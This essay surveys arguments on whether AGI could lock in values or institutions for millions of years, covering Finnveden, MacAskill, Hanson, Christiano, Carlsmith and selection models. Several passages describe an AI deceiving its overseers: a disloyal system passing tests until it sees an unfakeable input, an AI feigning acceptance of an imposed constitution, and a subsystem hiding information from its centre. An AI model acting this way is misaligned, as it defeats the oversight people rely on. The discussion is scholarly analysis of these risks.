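Finnveden and colleagues cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying humanity or permanently wrecking its civilisation this century. That is roughly 1 in a million per year, which would leave a civilisation only a 37% chance of surviving natural disasters for a million years. The argument requires a rate ten times lower, so it depends on an AI civilisation being considerably hardier than a human one.

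Confirming that an institution had reached the necessary standard would be hard. Showing with 95% confidence that a yearly risk is below 1 in 10 million would require observing about 30 million years of operation without a failure. Simulations could supply some of those years, but only as far as they reproduced the events that might make the institution fail. Confidence would therefore have to come mostly from understanding how the system works.

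### Keeping the AI systems faithful

Finnveden and colleagues call an AI system aligned with an institution's goal if it is at least as good at pursuing the goal as a very competent and motivated human, and if its errors are accidents. It may misjudge a harvest, but it never looks for ways to undermine the institution. A hostile agent would choose the most damaging actions, whereas random mistakes rarely combine to bring down a well-protected institution.

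They think lock-in requires only a relatively easy version of alignment. The systems don't have to be much more capable than humans. They can also be less efficient than unaligned systems, because an institution that already dominates the world can ban those and spend years studying each model. The systems' values don't have to match the founders' exactly. A system that mostly shared its founders' values, and never had to hand over power again, might preserve them better than a long succession of human heirs.

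Even a well-aligned system might not stay aligned. Error correction ensures that a computer runs its program correctly, but a program that learns can change its goals while running correctly. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions, all of which experience can alter, and an AGI's values might be too. A goal also depends on concepts. An AI told to protect "persons" might revise its idea of a person as it learns more and end up protecting something else.

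The proposed remedy is to give the most authority to the systems that have changed least. When a difficult question arose, the institution would start a copy of its original judge, exactly as it was when created, and brief it on the case. Because a briefing can be slanted, it would start many copies, give them the evidence in different orders and let them argue. It would frequently reset systems doing routine work to a tested state. Systems that needed long experience, such as those doing research, would work under supervisors that had seen less of the same material and had to approve each new design.

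The institution would also test its systems in simulated crises. A disloyal system could defeat such tests by behaving well until it saw something that the examiners could not fake, such as the factors of a very large number, which are extremely hard to find but easy to check by multiplication. The paper suggests close supervision whenever such an unprecedented input appears, together with tools for reading a model's internal computations. It considers it more likely than not that a determined institution could eventually develop AGI that was transparent enough, but acknowledges significant uncertainty.

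### Preventing disruption

The remaining threats are natural disasters and other agents. Asteroids and supervolcanoes endanger humanity mainly by filling the air with dust, which blocks sunlight and kills crops. Machines running on nuclear power or stored energy would not need crops, and biological diseases could not infect them. In one to two billion years the ageing sun will make the Earth uninhabitable for complex life, so an institution would have to move to other solar systems to last longer.

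The argument that the institution could withstand opposition from other agents rests on the assumption that it is already dominant. Its AI systems would do every essential job, so nobody could harm it by going on strike. Opponents would have to attack it instead, and it could watch for attacks. In the extreme case, it could assign a loyal AI to watch each person.

The paper's figures allow an estimate of what this would cost. In 2022, hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain rented for about $10 an hour, or $88,000 a year. Using that much hardware to watch each of eight billion people would have cost around $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade. At those rates, a thousandfold fall would take about 12 to 39 years and would reduce the cost to around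 $700 billion a year, less than 1% of world output in 2022.

Much less surveillance might be enough. The institution would mainly need to stop people from building weapons that could destroy it everywhere at once, and from escaping into space to found a rival. It might not need to control opinion, since the population couldn't overthrow it. Cybersecurity is the least certain part of the argument, because centralised power might be vulnerable to an attack that a more divided world would survive. The institution would also have trouble supervising AI systems more capable than its own, so it might have to ban them.

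A population unable to revolt could still have some power, because the founders could make an institution stable against everything except a few permitted sources of change, such as elections. This would protect a democracy from coups and fix its constitution, but its policies could keep changing, so it would not be a full end-state.

### Confidence and physical limits

Finnveden and colleagues think the steps about preserving information and preventing disruption are solid, but they are less sure about faithful execution. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, though they have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

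They are most confident about stability for millions of years on Earth, because an institution could achieve it by giving up growth and new technology. Its AI systems would then seldom meet situations its founders had not considered. Lasting for billions of years is harder because it requires space travel, and hence some progress. Leaving aside alien civilisations, they think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years, and they put the probability at no less than 20%.

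Aliens are the main exception because they might already be stronger when the two civilisations meet. The models cited in the paper put first contact billions of years away. The second law of thermodynamics sets an outer limit, since it implies that usable energy will eventually run out. Some unforeseen cosmic event might come sooner, and the paper notes that people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred of its 13 billion years.

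### An AGI-enforced constitution

The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more concrete version in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines a single dominant power, which might be a country, a company or an alliance, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely. It first aligns an AGI to understand the constitution and aim to enforce it. It then either lets the AGI run the country or has every military and police robot obey the constitution, refer disputes to the AGI and prevent anyone from building robots that don't do the same. It also stores copies of the AGI's neural weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, in several places.

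The enforcing systems will learn and change, so the power periodically reloads the original AGI and has it check whether they still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution, instead of relying on the Supreme Court. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) goes further and suggests continually replacing the whole AI workforce with fresh copies of one loyal model.

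Reloading the original model solves the problem of memory but does not ensure sound judgement. The model would have no information about the ten thousand years since the founding, so it would need a briefing. If the systems under inspection wrote the briefing, they could mislead the model. If the model researched the new world itself, what it learned might change it.

The check is also weaker if the newer systems are much more capable than their inspector, because the inspector may not understand what they are doing. An institution could avoid this by never improving its AI. It could also improve the AI in small steps, with many copies of each generation examining a slightly stronger successor. But small errors can accumulate over a long chain of approvals, and the original AI might not be able to assess the latest generation directly.

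### Immortality, designed successors and self-modification

MacAskill suggests that AGI could also make values last by keeping rulers from dying. He imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. Copying would matter more than ending ageing, because the regime would no longer depend on supporters with ambitions of their own. But the copies might turn against one another, since each might want the highest office.

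Rulers might also design their successors. Most future minds will probably be artificial, and their makers will choose what those minds want. With better biology, parents might be able to choose their children's preferences too. MacAskill thinks that the citizens of a dictatorship after AGI would therefore be likely to support it sincerely, so the regime would not need to watch them. The designers could also leave out the desire to be recognised as superior, which Hegel and Fukuyama thought drove political change. The same stability could arise without a dictator if each generation made sure that the next one shared its moral views.

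People may also learn to edit their own minds. A believer could choose to become unable to doubt a religion, or a party member could choose to become unable to change sides. Some edits would remove any motive to reverse them. For example, someone who chose to have a desire to obey a teacher, and a desire to keep it, would have no reason to undo either change. Such edits would affect the long-term future mainly if the people who made them held power for a very long time.

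The usual sources of disruption might disappear. At technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has made all the important inventions it ever will, no new technology could change the balance of power. If holding territory also took far fewer resources than seizing it, several powers could keep what they had indefinitely. MacAskill thinks this is plausible between star systems, in which case the way people first divided up space might matter for as long as civilisation lasted.

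### Lock-in escape velocity

None of this technology has to be ready at the start. MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return might therefore come well before anyone could build a permanent institution.

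Whether such a process leads to permanence depends on how quickly the risk falls. If every stage carries a 5% chance of failure, leaders who start with 10 years and double the period each time need 17 stages to pass a million years. Their chance of surviving all 17 is 0.95¹⁷, or about 42%, and it keeps falling towards zero with each further stage. But if the chance of failure halves each time, from 5% to 2.5% and so on, they have about a 90% chance of lasting indefinitely.

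MacAskill (2025) suggests in *Bootstrapping to viatopia* that a group that at first secures only its own position might later begin to fix particular laws or values, without having planned to. Jacob Watts, a commenter, objected that the example of the entrenched government assumes that the leaders' motives stay the same, whereas leaders who took emergency powers to survive a dangerous decade might not want them afterwards. In the earlier essay, MacAskill expects leaders to hold on to power because it helps people promote whatever they value and because giving it up might let someone worse take it.

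AGI might also give leaders their initial motive for stabilizing society. If machines thought much faster than people and sped up wars and inventions, human leaders could face centuries' worth of upheaval within their lifetimes. Finnveden and colleagues point out that these leaders might have to make society far more stable just to stay alive and in office. Once they had set up the necessary monitoring and enforcement, making society a few orders of magnitude more stable still might take little extra effort.

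In *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021), Holden Karnofsky gives a reason to think that lock-in, if feasible, is also likely. A society that has not locked anything in keeps getting new chances to do so, while a few years under a government that wants lock-in could settle matters indefinitely. If the chance were 0.1% a year, the cumulative chance would reach 63% after a thousand years and over 99% after five thousand. This calculation assumes that the yearly chance stays above some fixed level. People could try to keep it below that level by permanently blocking every route to lock-in, but such a ban would itself have to be extremely stable.

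### Whether values can be separated from learning

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that AI values would stay fixed. In the Overcoming Bias post *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal but often change their values greatly. Software is also immortal, but it "consistently rots". He also doubts that AGI will keep its values in a separate part that learning does not change, which he calls value modularity.

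*AGI and Lock-In* does not rely on immortality, which Hanson rightly says is not enough. When another reader, Jim Buhler, asked in the discussion of the paper about values that are separable from knowledge, Finnveden replied that if AGI had them, preserving its goals would just mean protecting one file. He had proposed resets, supervision and voting because he was mostly imagining the harder case, in which values and knowledge are mixed together. Software rot also often occurs because the machines and programs around an old program have changed, and the program will run as before if someone reproduces its original environment. An institution could do that for its original judge, though the judge would still have to rule on a world it had not been built for.

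Another worry is that the AI never adopts the values it is given. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that an AI that responds to reasons will regard a constitution imposed under threat of retraining as an external constraint, and will pretend to accept the rules while looking for ways around them. If the original model were like this, the institution would preserve the pretence in every fresh copy. The argument assumes, however, that the AI already has values separate from the constitution. If training gave it its values in the first place, it might have no other values that would lead it to resist. The paper suggests instead that AIs might come to value autonomy and creativity for their own sake. Those values might last, but founders would not be able to fix whatever values they chose.

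Finnveden and colleagues accept that alignment may fail, but they expect the result to be rule by misaligned AI systems, not a return to ordinary human politics. Michael Plant, another commenter, saw a tension between worrying that AI will faithfully preserve bad values and worrying that nobody can align it. Finnveden answered that even pessimists tend to think alignment can be solved in principle. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, a leading pessimist, who believes that people with a textbook from a century in the future could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months, but doubts that they will work out how in time without one.

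### Whether reflection would change the values

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, raised a problem that better storage cannot solve. He imagined a civilisation committed to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AIs finds a flawed argument that a new design would yield twice as much pleasure from the same resources. All the civilisation's AIs share a flaw in reasoning that makes them find the argument convincing, so no copy votes against it. The civilisation adopts the design, which produces something other than pleasure, and abandons its values while believing that it is serving them better.

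Finnveden replied in the discussion of *AGI and Lock-In* that a civilisation could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many different people and AIs review it. His best guess was that competent, open-minded civilisations would usually get such questions right in the end. A civilisation unwilling to take the risk could forbid all its AIs from doing anything resembling philosophy, though he thought this was a bad idea.

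Dai doubted that anyone could design a filter that reliably recognised dangerous reasoning. He also thought it difficult to stop philosophy while continuing with technology, since deciding how to use a new invention safely often raises philosophical questions. And he questioned the value of showing that lock-in is feasible without considering how much would be lost. If the only workable method lost 99% of the universe's potential value, that loss would matter more than the feasibility. A fair reply is that an unscrupulous ruler might accept the loss. But Dai's objection is serious for anyone who hopes to combine settled institutions with continued discovery, because the safest methods in the paper work by limiting discovery.

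Reflection might also lead everyone to the same values. If there are moral truths that any careful thinker will eventually find, institutions that allow philosophy will converge on them from many starting points. Values would then become stable, but the founders could not choose them. Finnveden and colleagues concede that their claim about a wide variety of values would then hold only for institutions that refused to investigate certain questions.

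### Whether a single power would stay united

"God Hates Singletons" (2023), an essay in Palladium, accepts that AI may become enormously powerful but denies that any power can remain united. It argues that minds and states hold together only while they face outside resistance. A government needs armies, intelligence agencies, industries and cities, and even if all of them agree on ultimate values, their practical interests conflict. Once the government has no external enemy, each of them can gain only at the expense of the others. Eventually factions go to war, and the war destroys any values that do not help to win it.

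The essay also argues that acting successfully on a set of values changes the world until it is no longer clear what those values mean. Americans had a fairly clear idea of liberty in the eighteenth century, but the society they built on it has changed so much that the meaning of liberty is now disputed. An AI that transformed the world faster would reach this point sooner. People cope by letting their values change and seeing what works, but a permanent institution must not do this.

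Much of the evidence for factional conflict comes from human organisations. A general who wants a larger army may also want promotion, and may be loyal to old comrades. An AI doing the same job need not have those motives. Finnveden and colleagues also propose that one central source interpret the institution's goal, and that every other system aim to do what that source wants. If two departments disagreed, both would want the source to decide. Relying on one source creates a single point of failure, so they suggest using several interpreters that settle their differences before issuing a ruling.

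That reply depends on how well the AI is aligned. A department that had to maximise energy production might hide information from the centre if its training had rewarded output more reliably than honesty. Distance would make the problem worse, because a message to a nearby star takes years and the departments there would have to make many decisions alone.

The essay also uses mathematical results to suggest that no agent can fully model itself. Gödel's incompleteness theorems show that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, and Turing showed that no general method can predict, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. The essay adds that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute spent years looking for provably stable designs without success. These theorems rule out a certain kind of guarantee, but a high probability of success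 is still possible, because engineers can often verify a particular program even though no method works for all programs. However, an institution meant to last a million years needs an extremely high probability of success, and it is hard to be confident of that without a proof.

### Hanson on permanence, and the problem of rivals

Hanson also says that "forever just isn't at issue", because even a power that dominated the Earth for a very long time would face competition from expanding alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues allow for aliens too, and his objection doesn't affect their claim about millions of years. An institution that lasted a billion years would not be a literal end-state, but it would have lasted thousands of times longer than our species has existed.

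Hanson's more immediate doubt is about how one power would come to dominate. He thinks MacAskill's argument needs a single AI to improve itself so quickly that it overtakes the rest of the world, a scenario he has long been sceptical of. MacAskill replies, in effect, that a whole country or alliance could pull ahead, because even a small lead could become decisive if AI made growth accelerate.

Karnofsky thinks competition between societies is the source of change that technology is least likely to remove. Better machines can end ageing, crop failure and administrative disorder, but a government's enemies can use them too. He suggests that competition might still end if one society gained a large enough lead, if the major powers agreed to divide up the galaxy, or if settlements in space proved easy to defend. Finnveden and colleagues agree that rivalry among several powers could in practice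 prevent lock-in. They give a non-trivial probability to one institution becoming dominant, and also to rivals reaching a lasting compromise or each becoming stable, but they do not try to show that any of these will happen.

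## Models of selection among values and institutions

A government without rivals can protect its values by giving up growth and new technology, but a government with rivals may lose out to them if it does this. Suppose several groups hold different values, and some of those values make their holders slightly better at gaining wealth, territory or followers. If each group passes its values on, the better competitors will gradually control more of the world, even though nobody changes their mind or intends the result. This process, called selection, can undo a settlement that every party meant to keep.

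### The erosion argument

Nick Bostrom applied this idea to future minds in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He challenged the common assumption that evolution tends towards higher and more worthwhile forms of life, describing two ways it could remove everything people care about while still producing complex and intelligent organisation. In one, uploaded minds save effort by handing more and more of their thinking to standard software, until nobody conscious is left. In the other, minds stay conscious, but those that spend time on play or friendship lose out to those that only work. He argued that under some conditions only worldwide control over which traits lead to success could prevent such outcomes.

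Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from population growth. In a passage quoted in *Behold the Pale Child Escaping Moloch's Mad Maze*, he says wealth per person has risen lately only because income has grown faster than population. People in rich countries have fewer children, but groups such as the Hutterites and the Mormons grow much faster than their neighbours. Hanson expects such groups eventually to grow faster than the economy and bring income per person down to near subsistence, unless strong central controls prevent it. This assumes children keep their parents' customs. If enough of them join the surrounding culture instead, the group grows more slowly and its customs may never take over.

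Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) describes "multipolar traps", in which people competing for one thing can get ahead by sacrificing another. In one of his examples, rats on a fertile island have time to make art until their numbers reach the limit of what the island can feed. A few rats then give up art to look for food, and the rest must do the same or starve. An authoritarian government might prevent such competition at home, but Alexander thinks it would probably lose to foreign societies without such restraints. He hopes for a "Gardener", a singleton that would govern everything in the interest of human values.

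*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that this pessimism assumes people are completely selfish, and that niceness might win if they were only 95% selfish. A little concern for others could well persuade fishermen to keep to a quota that is almost in their own interest. But if generous fishermen go out of business more often, selection will gradually remove that concern too.

Carlsmith thinks Alexander's essay treats two different problems as one. The first is negative-sum competition, which better bargaining could reduce. The second is that good values might be at a disadvantage even when the parties waste nothing, in which case the winners have no reason to want an agreement.

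### Copying a rival's strategy

Whether good values are at a disadvantage depends on which strategies their holders can copy. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers a world that humans share with AIs whose goals conflict with theirs. The assumption is that for any strategy such an AI could use to influence the long-run future, a group of humans of similar size has an analogous strategy that gains about as much "flexible influence", meaning power and resources that can later be used for any purpose. The name comes from game theory. In some symmetrical games, the second player cannot have a winning strategy, because the first player could make a harmless opening move and then use that strategy too.

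A proof by Jessica Taylor starts with an unaligned AI that controls 1% of the world's resources and humans who control the other 99%. It divides the humans into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group plays as well as the AI, then by symmetry all 100 players expect the same share of the future. The shares must add up to one, so each player expects 1/100, and the humans together expect 99/100.

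If the assumption held for value systems in general, competition would leave each with roughly its starting share. People who loved leisure could work as hard as everyone else during the competition and enjoy their leisure afterwards, as long as the competition eventually ended.

*Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* points out that Taylor's proof works only for zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is always another's loss. Real conflicts are not zero-sum. An AI that didn't care about human lives could threaten to destroy them, and humans might have nothing comparable to threaten in return.

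Wei Dai objected that people often care more about the near future than a rival AI would. In his post, Christiano treats this as a one-time advantage for the AI. If the humans in the example invested only a tenth of their resources in long-run influence while the AI invested everything, they would invest 9.9 units to the AI's 1, and the human share would fall from 99% to about 91%. It would fall no further, because both sides would compete equally hard from then on. Dai thought even one such loss could forfeit much of the future's potential value.

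Dai also doubted that humans could copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand. He argued that an AI that deferred to its users would go along with their mistakes, which an unaligned rival would exploit. Christiano answered that users do not have to understand the strategy. Users can want an AI to keep them in control and gather resources, and let it judge which resources are worth having. But he added that people may hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seems a good idea at the time.

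### Values that cost their holders something

Carlsmith accepts that biological humans will eventually be uncompetitive as workers, but he separates labour from the values that direct it. When parents hire a guard to protect their children, the guard's work serves the parents' values. AI systems might similarly compete on behalf of human values. Schaeffer's notes on Carlsmith's workshop talk distinguish two "alignment taxes" that would remain. Better engineering could remove the first, which is the extra cost of developing and deploying AI that has the intended values, but not the second, which comes from what those values require.

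Carlsmith's main example of a rival that others cannot match is the "locusts," which value only expansion. They might burn most of a galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. At half the speed of light, a 1% gain would save about 20 million years on a journey of a billion light years, and whoever arrived first might keep what they found. Rivals with other values could match that speed only by burning the resources they were competing for. An AI that wants to make paperclips and a society that wants happy citizens could agree to expand slowly, because both need resources for later. They could not reach that agreement with the locusts, which would not regard the burning as a loss.

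How much this matters depends on whether space is defence-dominant. If holding a star system takes far fewer resources than seizing one, locusts keep whatever they reach first but cannot take what others already hold. If attack is easier, everyone else has to keep building weapons, which locusts would willingly do anyway.

Carlsmith lists several more ordinary disadvantages. People with moral constraints may refuse to lie or steal when their rivals will do both, or reject an effective strategy because it involves suffering or tyranny. Anyone who cares about biological humans has to protect fragile bodies. Guarding against value drift takes time and resources that a group indifferent to drift can spend on growth. Some values may also be easier to spread by persuasion. *Categorising the ways that the strategy-stealing assumption can fail* adds that people find it easier to build AI systems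 and institutions around goals they can check, and to coordinate around simple ones. For example, a ministry can measure steel output more easily than its citizens' wellbeing.

Some of these differences could also help good values; for example, traders may prefer a partner who refuses to cheat. Carlsmith concedes that his argument lets him choose whichever rival suits it. It would be very surprising if no possible value system had an advantage over ours, but only rivals that actually arise can do harm. He also doubts that competitiveness is a single scale, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, selection might cycle among them and never produce a final winner.

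Carlsmith's remedy is to stop the most dangerous value systems from arising or growing, which requires something like the dominant institution described by Finnveden and colleagues. He finds that prospect frightening but thinks the best futures would need a good deal of such prevention. His list shows that disadvantages are possible, but he does not say how large they are or how quickly they would take effect.

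### How long a small advantage takes to win

Consider two value systems whose holders' resources grow by 5.0% and 4.9% a year, with the faster one starting at 1% of the total. If *s* is its share, the ratio s/(1 − s) is multiplied each year by 1.05/1.049. To reach 99%, this ratio has to rise from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801. The time required is

t = ln(9,801) / ln(1.05/1.049) ≈ 9.19 / 0.000953 ≈ 9,600 years

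By then the total would have grown by a factor of about 10²⁰², which Hanson's passage shows cannot happen. He calculates that even if income doubled only once a century, it would grow by a factor of 10³⁰⁰⁰ in a million years, whereas our galaxy contains about 10⁷⁰ atoms. If growth continued at these rates until there was an economy as large as today's for every one of those atoms, it would stop after about 3,400 years, with the faster system holding only 20% of the total. A trillionfold expansion would take less than 600 years and raise the faster system's share from 1% to 1.7%.

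The outcome therefore depends heavily on starting shares and on the gap between growth rates. If the faster system had begun with 10%, it would have held about 73% after the same 3,400 years. With growth rates of 5% and 4%, it would go from 1% to 99% in about 960 years, while the total grew by a factor of around 10¹⁸, which a civilisation spreading through space might conceivably manage. Wiblin's warning that whoever grows faster eventually dominates holds for large differences but may fail for small ones, because growth could end before the faster system dominates.

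Selection can continue after growth has stopped, as long as things still need replacing. Suppose the total is fixed, 1% of all positions and property becomes vacant each year, and one value system wins vacancies at a rate 10% higher than its share would suggest. That system again takes about 9,600 years to go from 1% to 99%, and this time no physical limit intervenes. If only 0.01% became vacant each year, the same change would take almost a million years. If nothing ever became vacant, the shares would never change. To survive competition, a settlement must therefore make replacement very rare or prevent it from favouring any particular values. Error-corrected digital minds and secure borders would make replacement rare, and a rule that every official must appoint a successor with the same values would be an attempt to keep it neutral.

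### Whether values and competition will decouple

Values and competition would "decouple" if the values that dominate the world stopped depending on what helps their holders compete. This could happen if a single AI improved itself far beyond all others, settled on a goal and pursued it from then on. It could also happen through perfect delegation, in which many AI systems design successors that share their values exactly, making the initial distribution of values permanent. The alternative to both is continuing competition, in which AI systems could not guarantee their successors' values, and those values would keep changing through chance and selection.

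The case for continuing competition is that agents who care what their successors value are at a disadvantage. A sensible pleasure-seeker can avoid being outcompeted by hard workers through strategy-stealing, which here means working hard now and enjoying the proceeds later. But this plan succeeds only if the pleasure-seeker's later self, or successor, still wants pleasure, and ensuring that requires checks that use up resources. An agent that is happy for any successor to hold power, whatever its values, can skip these checks, adopt untested designs and copy itself freely. People already face similar choices about whether to protect their values. Some give to charity while young because they fear losing the wish to, and some believers avoid new ideas that might weaken their faith.

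A careless agent can spread its values faster than a careful one if it makes enough successors. Suppose a careful agent makes two successors per generation, of which 99% keep its values, while a careless agent spends less time checking and makes three, of which 70% do. The number of agents holding the careful agent's values then multiplies by 1.98 per generation, and the number holding the careless agent's values by 2.1. After ten generations, about 930 agents hold the careful agent's values and 1,670 hold the careless agent's, alongside a large population that has drifted to other values. But if only 60% of the careless agent's successors kept its values, their number would multiply by 1.8 and fall behind. Selection therefore favours the combination of speed and fidelity that spreads values fastest, even if fidelity is imperfect.

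Carelessness is also an advantage only when agents have room to expand. If resources allow each agent only one successor, the multipliers are 0.99 and 0.7, and the careful agent does better. Pressure against stable values should therefore be strongest when new territory or new technology is opening up, and weaker once a civilisation has used up its opportunities. This somewhat supports the idea that values might settle at technological maturity, although they might have changed a great deal before then.

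Those who expect decoupling reply that AI systems will be able to copy themselves exactly and inspect one another's minds, so checking will take almost no resources. If the careful agent could also make three successors, its values would multiply by 2.97 and easily win. But AI systems can also change their own designs far more radically than people can, which leaves more to check. Protecting a separate file of goals would take few resources, but as Hanson argued, learning systems may not have one.

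Defenders of continuing competition also point out that the most powerful countries today are not the ones that control their citizens' opinions most strictly. This suggests that protecting values too zealously puts a state at a disadvantage. Carlsmith considers this kind of evidence weak, because a century or so of experience covers very few of the possible political strategies.

Two more abstract arguments for decoupling are less persuasive. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any goal can accompany any level of intelligence. This implies that capable minds with good values are possible, but not that they are as likely to arise or as easy to reproduce as others. Coherence theorems imply that agents without consistent preferences will waste resources, but a wish for one's successors to prosper, whatever they want, is consistent.

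Early choices could still matter if competition continues. Agents have to adapt largely to one another, so there can be many stable combinations of strategies, and history can determine which one a society reaches. Living things still carry traits inherited from ancestors hundreds of millions of years ago, despite fierce competition throughout. Present values might leave similar traces, though nobody could guarantee that any given value would survive. Continuing competition would also make a future devoted entirely to paperclips less likely, because an AI that guarded such a goal fanatically would face the same competitive disadvantage as any other agent that guarded its goals that way.

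*The Theory of Strategic Evolution* (2025) presents a mathematical model of selection among self-replicating AI agents. In this model, a system with several levels, such as agents, firms and governments, is stable only if the spectral radius of a certain matrix is below 1. This number is roughly the factor by which a disturbance grows or shrinks each time it passes through the system. Over ten rounds, a disturbance shrinks to about a third of its size if the number is 0.9 and grows to about two and a half times its size if it is 1.1. The modeled system begins to cycle when the corresponding quantity reaches 1.

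The paper also derives an impossibility result. If agents can turn themselves into any possible design, the model no longer has a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as a system approaches equilibrium. Alignment then requires limits on self-modification. Giving each AI a pleasant personality is not enough, because selection favours whichever variants spread. This result agrees with the engineering argument that the safest institutions restrict change, but both leave open who would impose the restrictions on competing powers.

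### States that no longer need their citizens

Selection may act on institutions even if everyone's personal values stay the same. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought. Pay for labour has made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70%, so firms mostly sell to people who earn their money by working. That would no longer be true if AI did the work.

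A government that needs taxpayers, skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to build schools and extend political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income, need their citizens less, and their rulers can use that income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put every government in this position, because governments could live on taxes from AI profits and would no longer need human soldiers. If AI systems also drafted and interpreted the law, citizens might no longer understand the rules they lived under.

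This could happen without a plot by AI systems or their owners. A company hands decisions to AI because its competitors do, and a state automates its defence because other states might. In the paper's account, companies and states that resist eventually lose their place to those that don't. Something similar could happen in culture. Ideologies that destroy their followers have usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading ideas that are ruinous for humans.

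The obvious remedies may shift the problem rather than solve it. If a government taxed AI companies and paid every citizen an income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that humans could permanently lose influence over their civilisation, even while growing richer at first.

This conclusion assumes that AI will replace people in almost every role, that competition will punish those who hold back, and that people will fail to coordinate in time. It also assumes that states serve their citizens mainly because they need them. Norway has a large oil income and is still a responsive democracy, though it also taxes its people heavily and was democratic before it found the oil. Habit, law and conviction evidently have some influence, at least for some decades. Engineers could also build security systems that refuse unlawful orders, as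 some soldiers do, if governments were willing to buy them.

LawAI's *Liberalism Forever* (2026) offers a historical reason to think that forecasts of collapse underestimate how well liberal societies adapt. Marx looked at early industrial capitalism and predicted a crisis, but wages today are far higher than in his time, inequality is lower and political power is more widely spread. The first countries to industrialise were liberal, and their institutions responded with the welfare state and other measures that nobody could have predicted in detail.

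Kulveit and colleagues can answer that factories needed workers and armies needed recruits, so their account also predicts that industrial states would share power. The history therefore fits both views equally well. Telling them apart would require knowing how liberal institutions behave when the people they serve have little economic or military value.

### Selection among states

"Anarchy as Architect" (*International Studies Quarterly*, 2024), by the political scientist Morgan MacInnes and colleagues, examines how rivalry shapes governments from within. MacInnes presented related work with Allan Dafoe at the first post-AGI workshop. According to Schaeffer's notes, the argument is that a society's institutions affect both how well its members live and how well it competes, so institutions are subject to selection. On this account, if competition is fierce enough, even a technology that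 looks harmless can make life worse by giving an advantage to institutions that limit welfare.

AI could give repressive states a competitive advantage over free ones, as an invented example shows. Let a state's power be its output multiplied by the fraction it can devote to competition. A free state produces 100 and can devote 20%, so its power is 20. A repressive state can devote 30%, but its resentful workers produce only 60, so its power is 18. AI workers then raise output to 110 in the free state and 80 in the repressive one. Both are richer, but the free state's power is now 22 and the repressive state's is 24. The repressive state can now conquer the free state or frighten it into adopting repressive methods.

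Schaeffer could not decide whether the talk was full of platitudes or clearly wrong. The premises are close to truisms, and the interesting part is an empirical claim about size. The argument holds only if welfare-limiting institutions gain more from a new technology than free ones do, and if competition is severe enough to remove or convert the losers. It also assumes that a free state cannot become equally strong in some other way.

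There is some evidence that competition changes states. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, over two hundred years of technology adoption, that countries adopt new technologies faster when power is less concentrated, because their leaders fear attack or coercion. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, argues that sovereign territorial states gained an advantage over rival forms of organisation partly because they rationalised their economies, for example by standardising weights and measures, and so became better at waging war. Neither finding shows that competition lowers welfare, and standard measures also help merchants.

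Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, casts doubt on the idea that states evolve towards a single form. Early governments were diverse, and later ones innovated and frequently collapsed. Successful modern states also differ from one another. Selection may have been too weak, or conditions too changeable, for one design to prevail. A model of steady selection could still accurately describe a future in which AI made copying institutions faster and more exact.

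The economists Levine and Modica model conflict in which more powerful states have the advantage, whether or not their citizens live well. Their theory predicts that one state will usually dominate its region unless outsiders are strong enough to interfere. They compare the populations on the edges of Eurasia's main regions. Mongolia had less than 0.5% of China's population, whereas England had about 8% of continental Europe's and Scandinavia about 5%. The theory therefore predicts that hegemony would be more common in China than in Europe, and it was. A world government would have no outsiders, so if the model applied to it, its dominance should last. But because the model favors power, it does not imply that such a government would treat its people well.

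### Two states or many

Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, responded directly to MacInnes at the workshop. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, Patell used evolutionary game theory to argue that equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare can emerge under certain conditions, such as when only two states compete. In his six-minute talk, he established that this outcome was possible but did not predict that it would occur.

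A simple game, which is not Patell's own, suggests why the number of states might matter. Each state either protects its citizens' welfare or sacrifices some of it for power. If all protect, each government values the result at 10. One that sacrifices welfare while the others protect gets 8, because the extra power does not quite make up for the loss. A state that protects while any rival sacrifices gets 2, and one that sacrifices when a rival has done so gets 5. If *p* is the probability that every rival protects, protecting is the better choice when

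10p + 2(1 − p) > 8p + 5(1 − p)

which means that *p* must be above 0.6. Suppose each rival has an independent 90% chance of protecting. With one rival, *p* is 0.9 and protection is the better choice. With five rivals, *p* is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, and it is not.

This result depends on governments caring about their citizens' welfare and being able to choose their institutions. In MacInnes's argument, what governments care about does not matter, because the less powerful ones disappear. If the state that sacrificed welfare could conquer the other, the protective equilibrium would not return even if the conquering government regretted the sacrifice. Patell's reply therefore seems most relevant to two powers that can deter each other, and MacInnes's argument to a system of many states in which states often fall.

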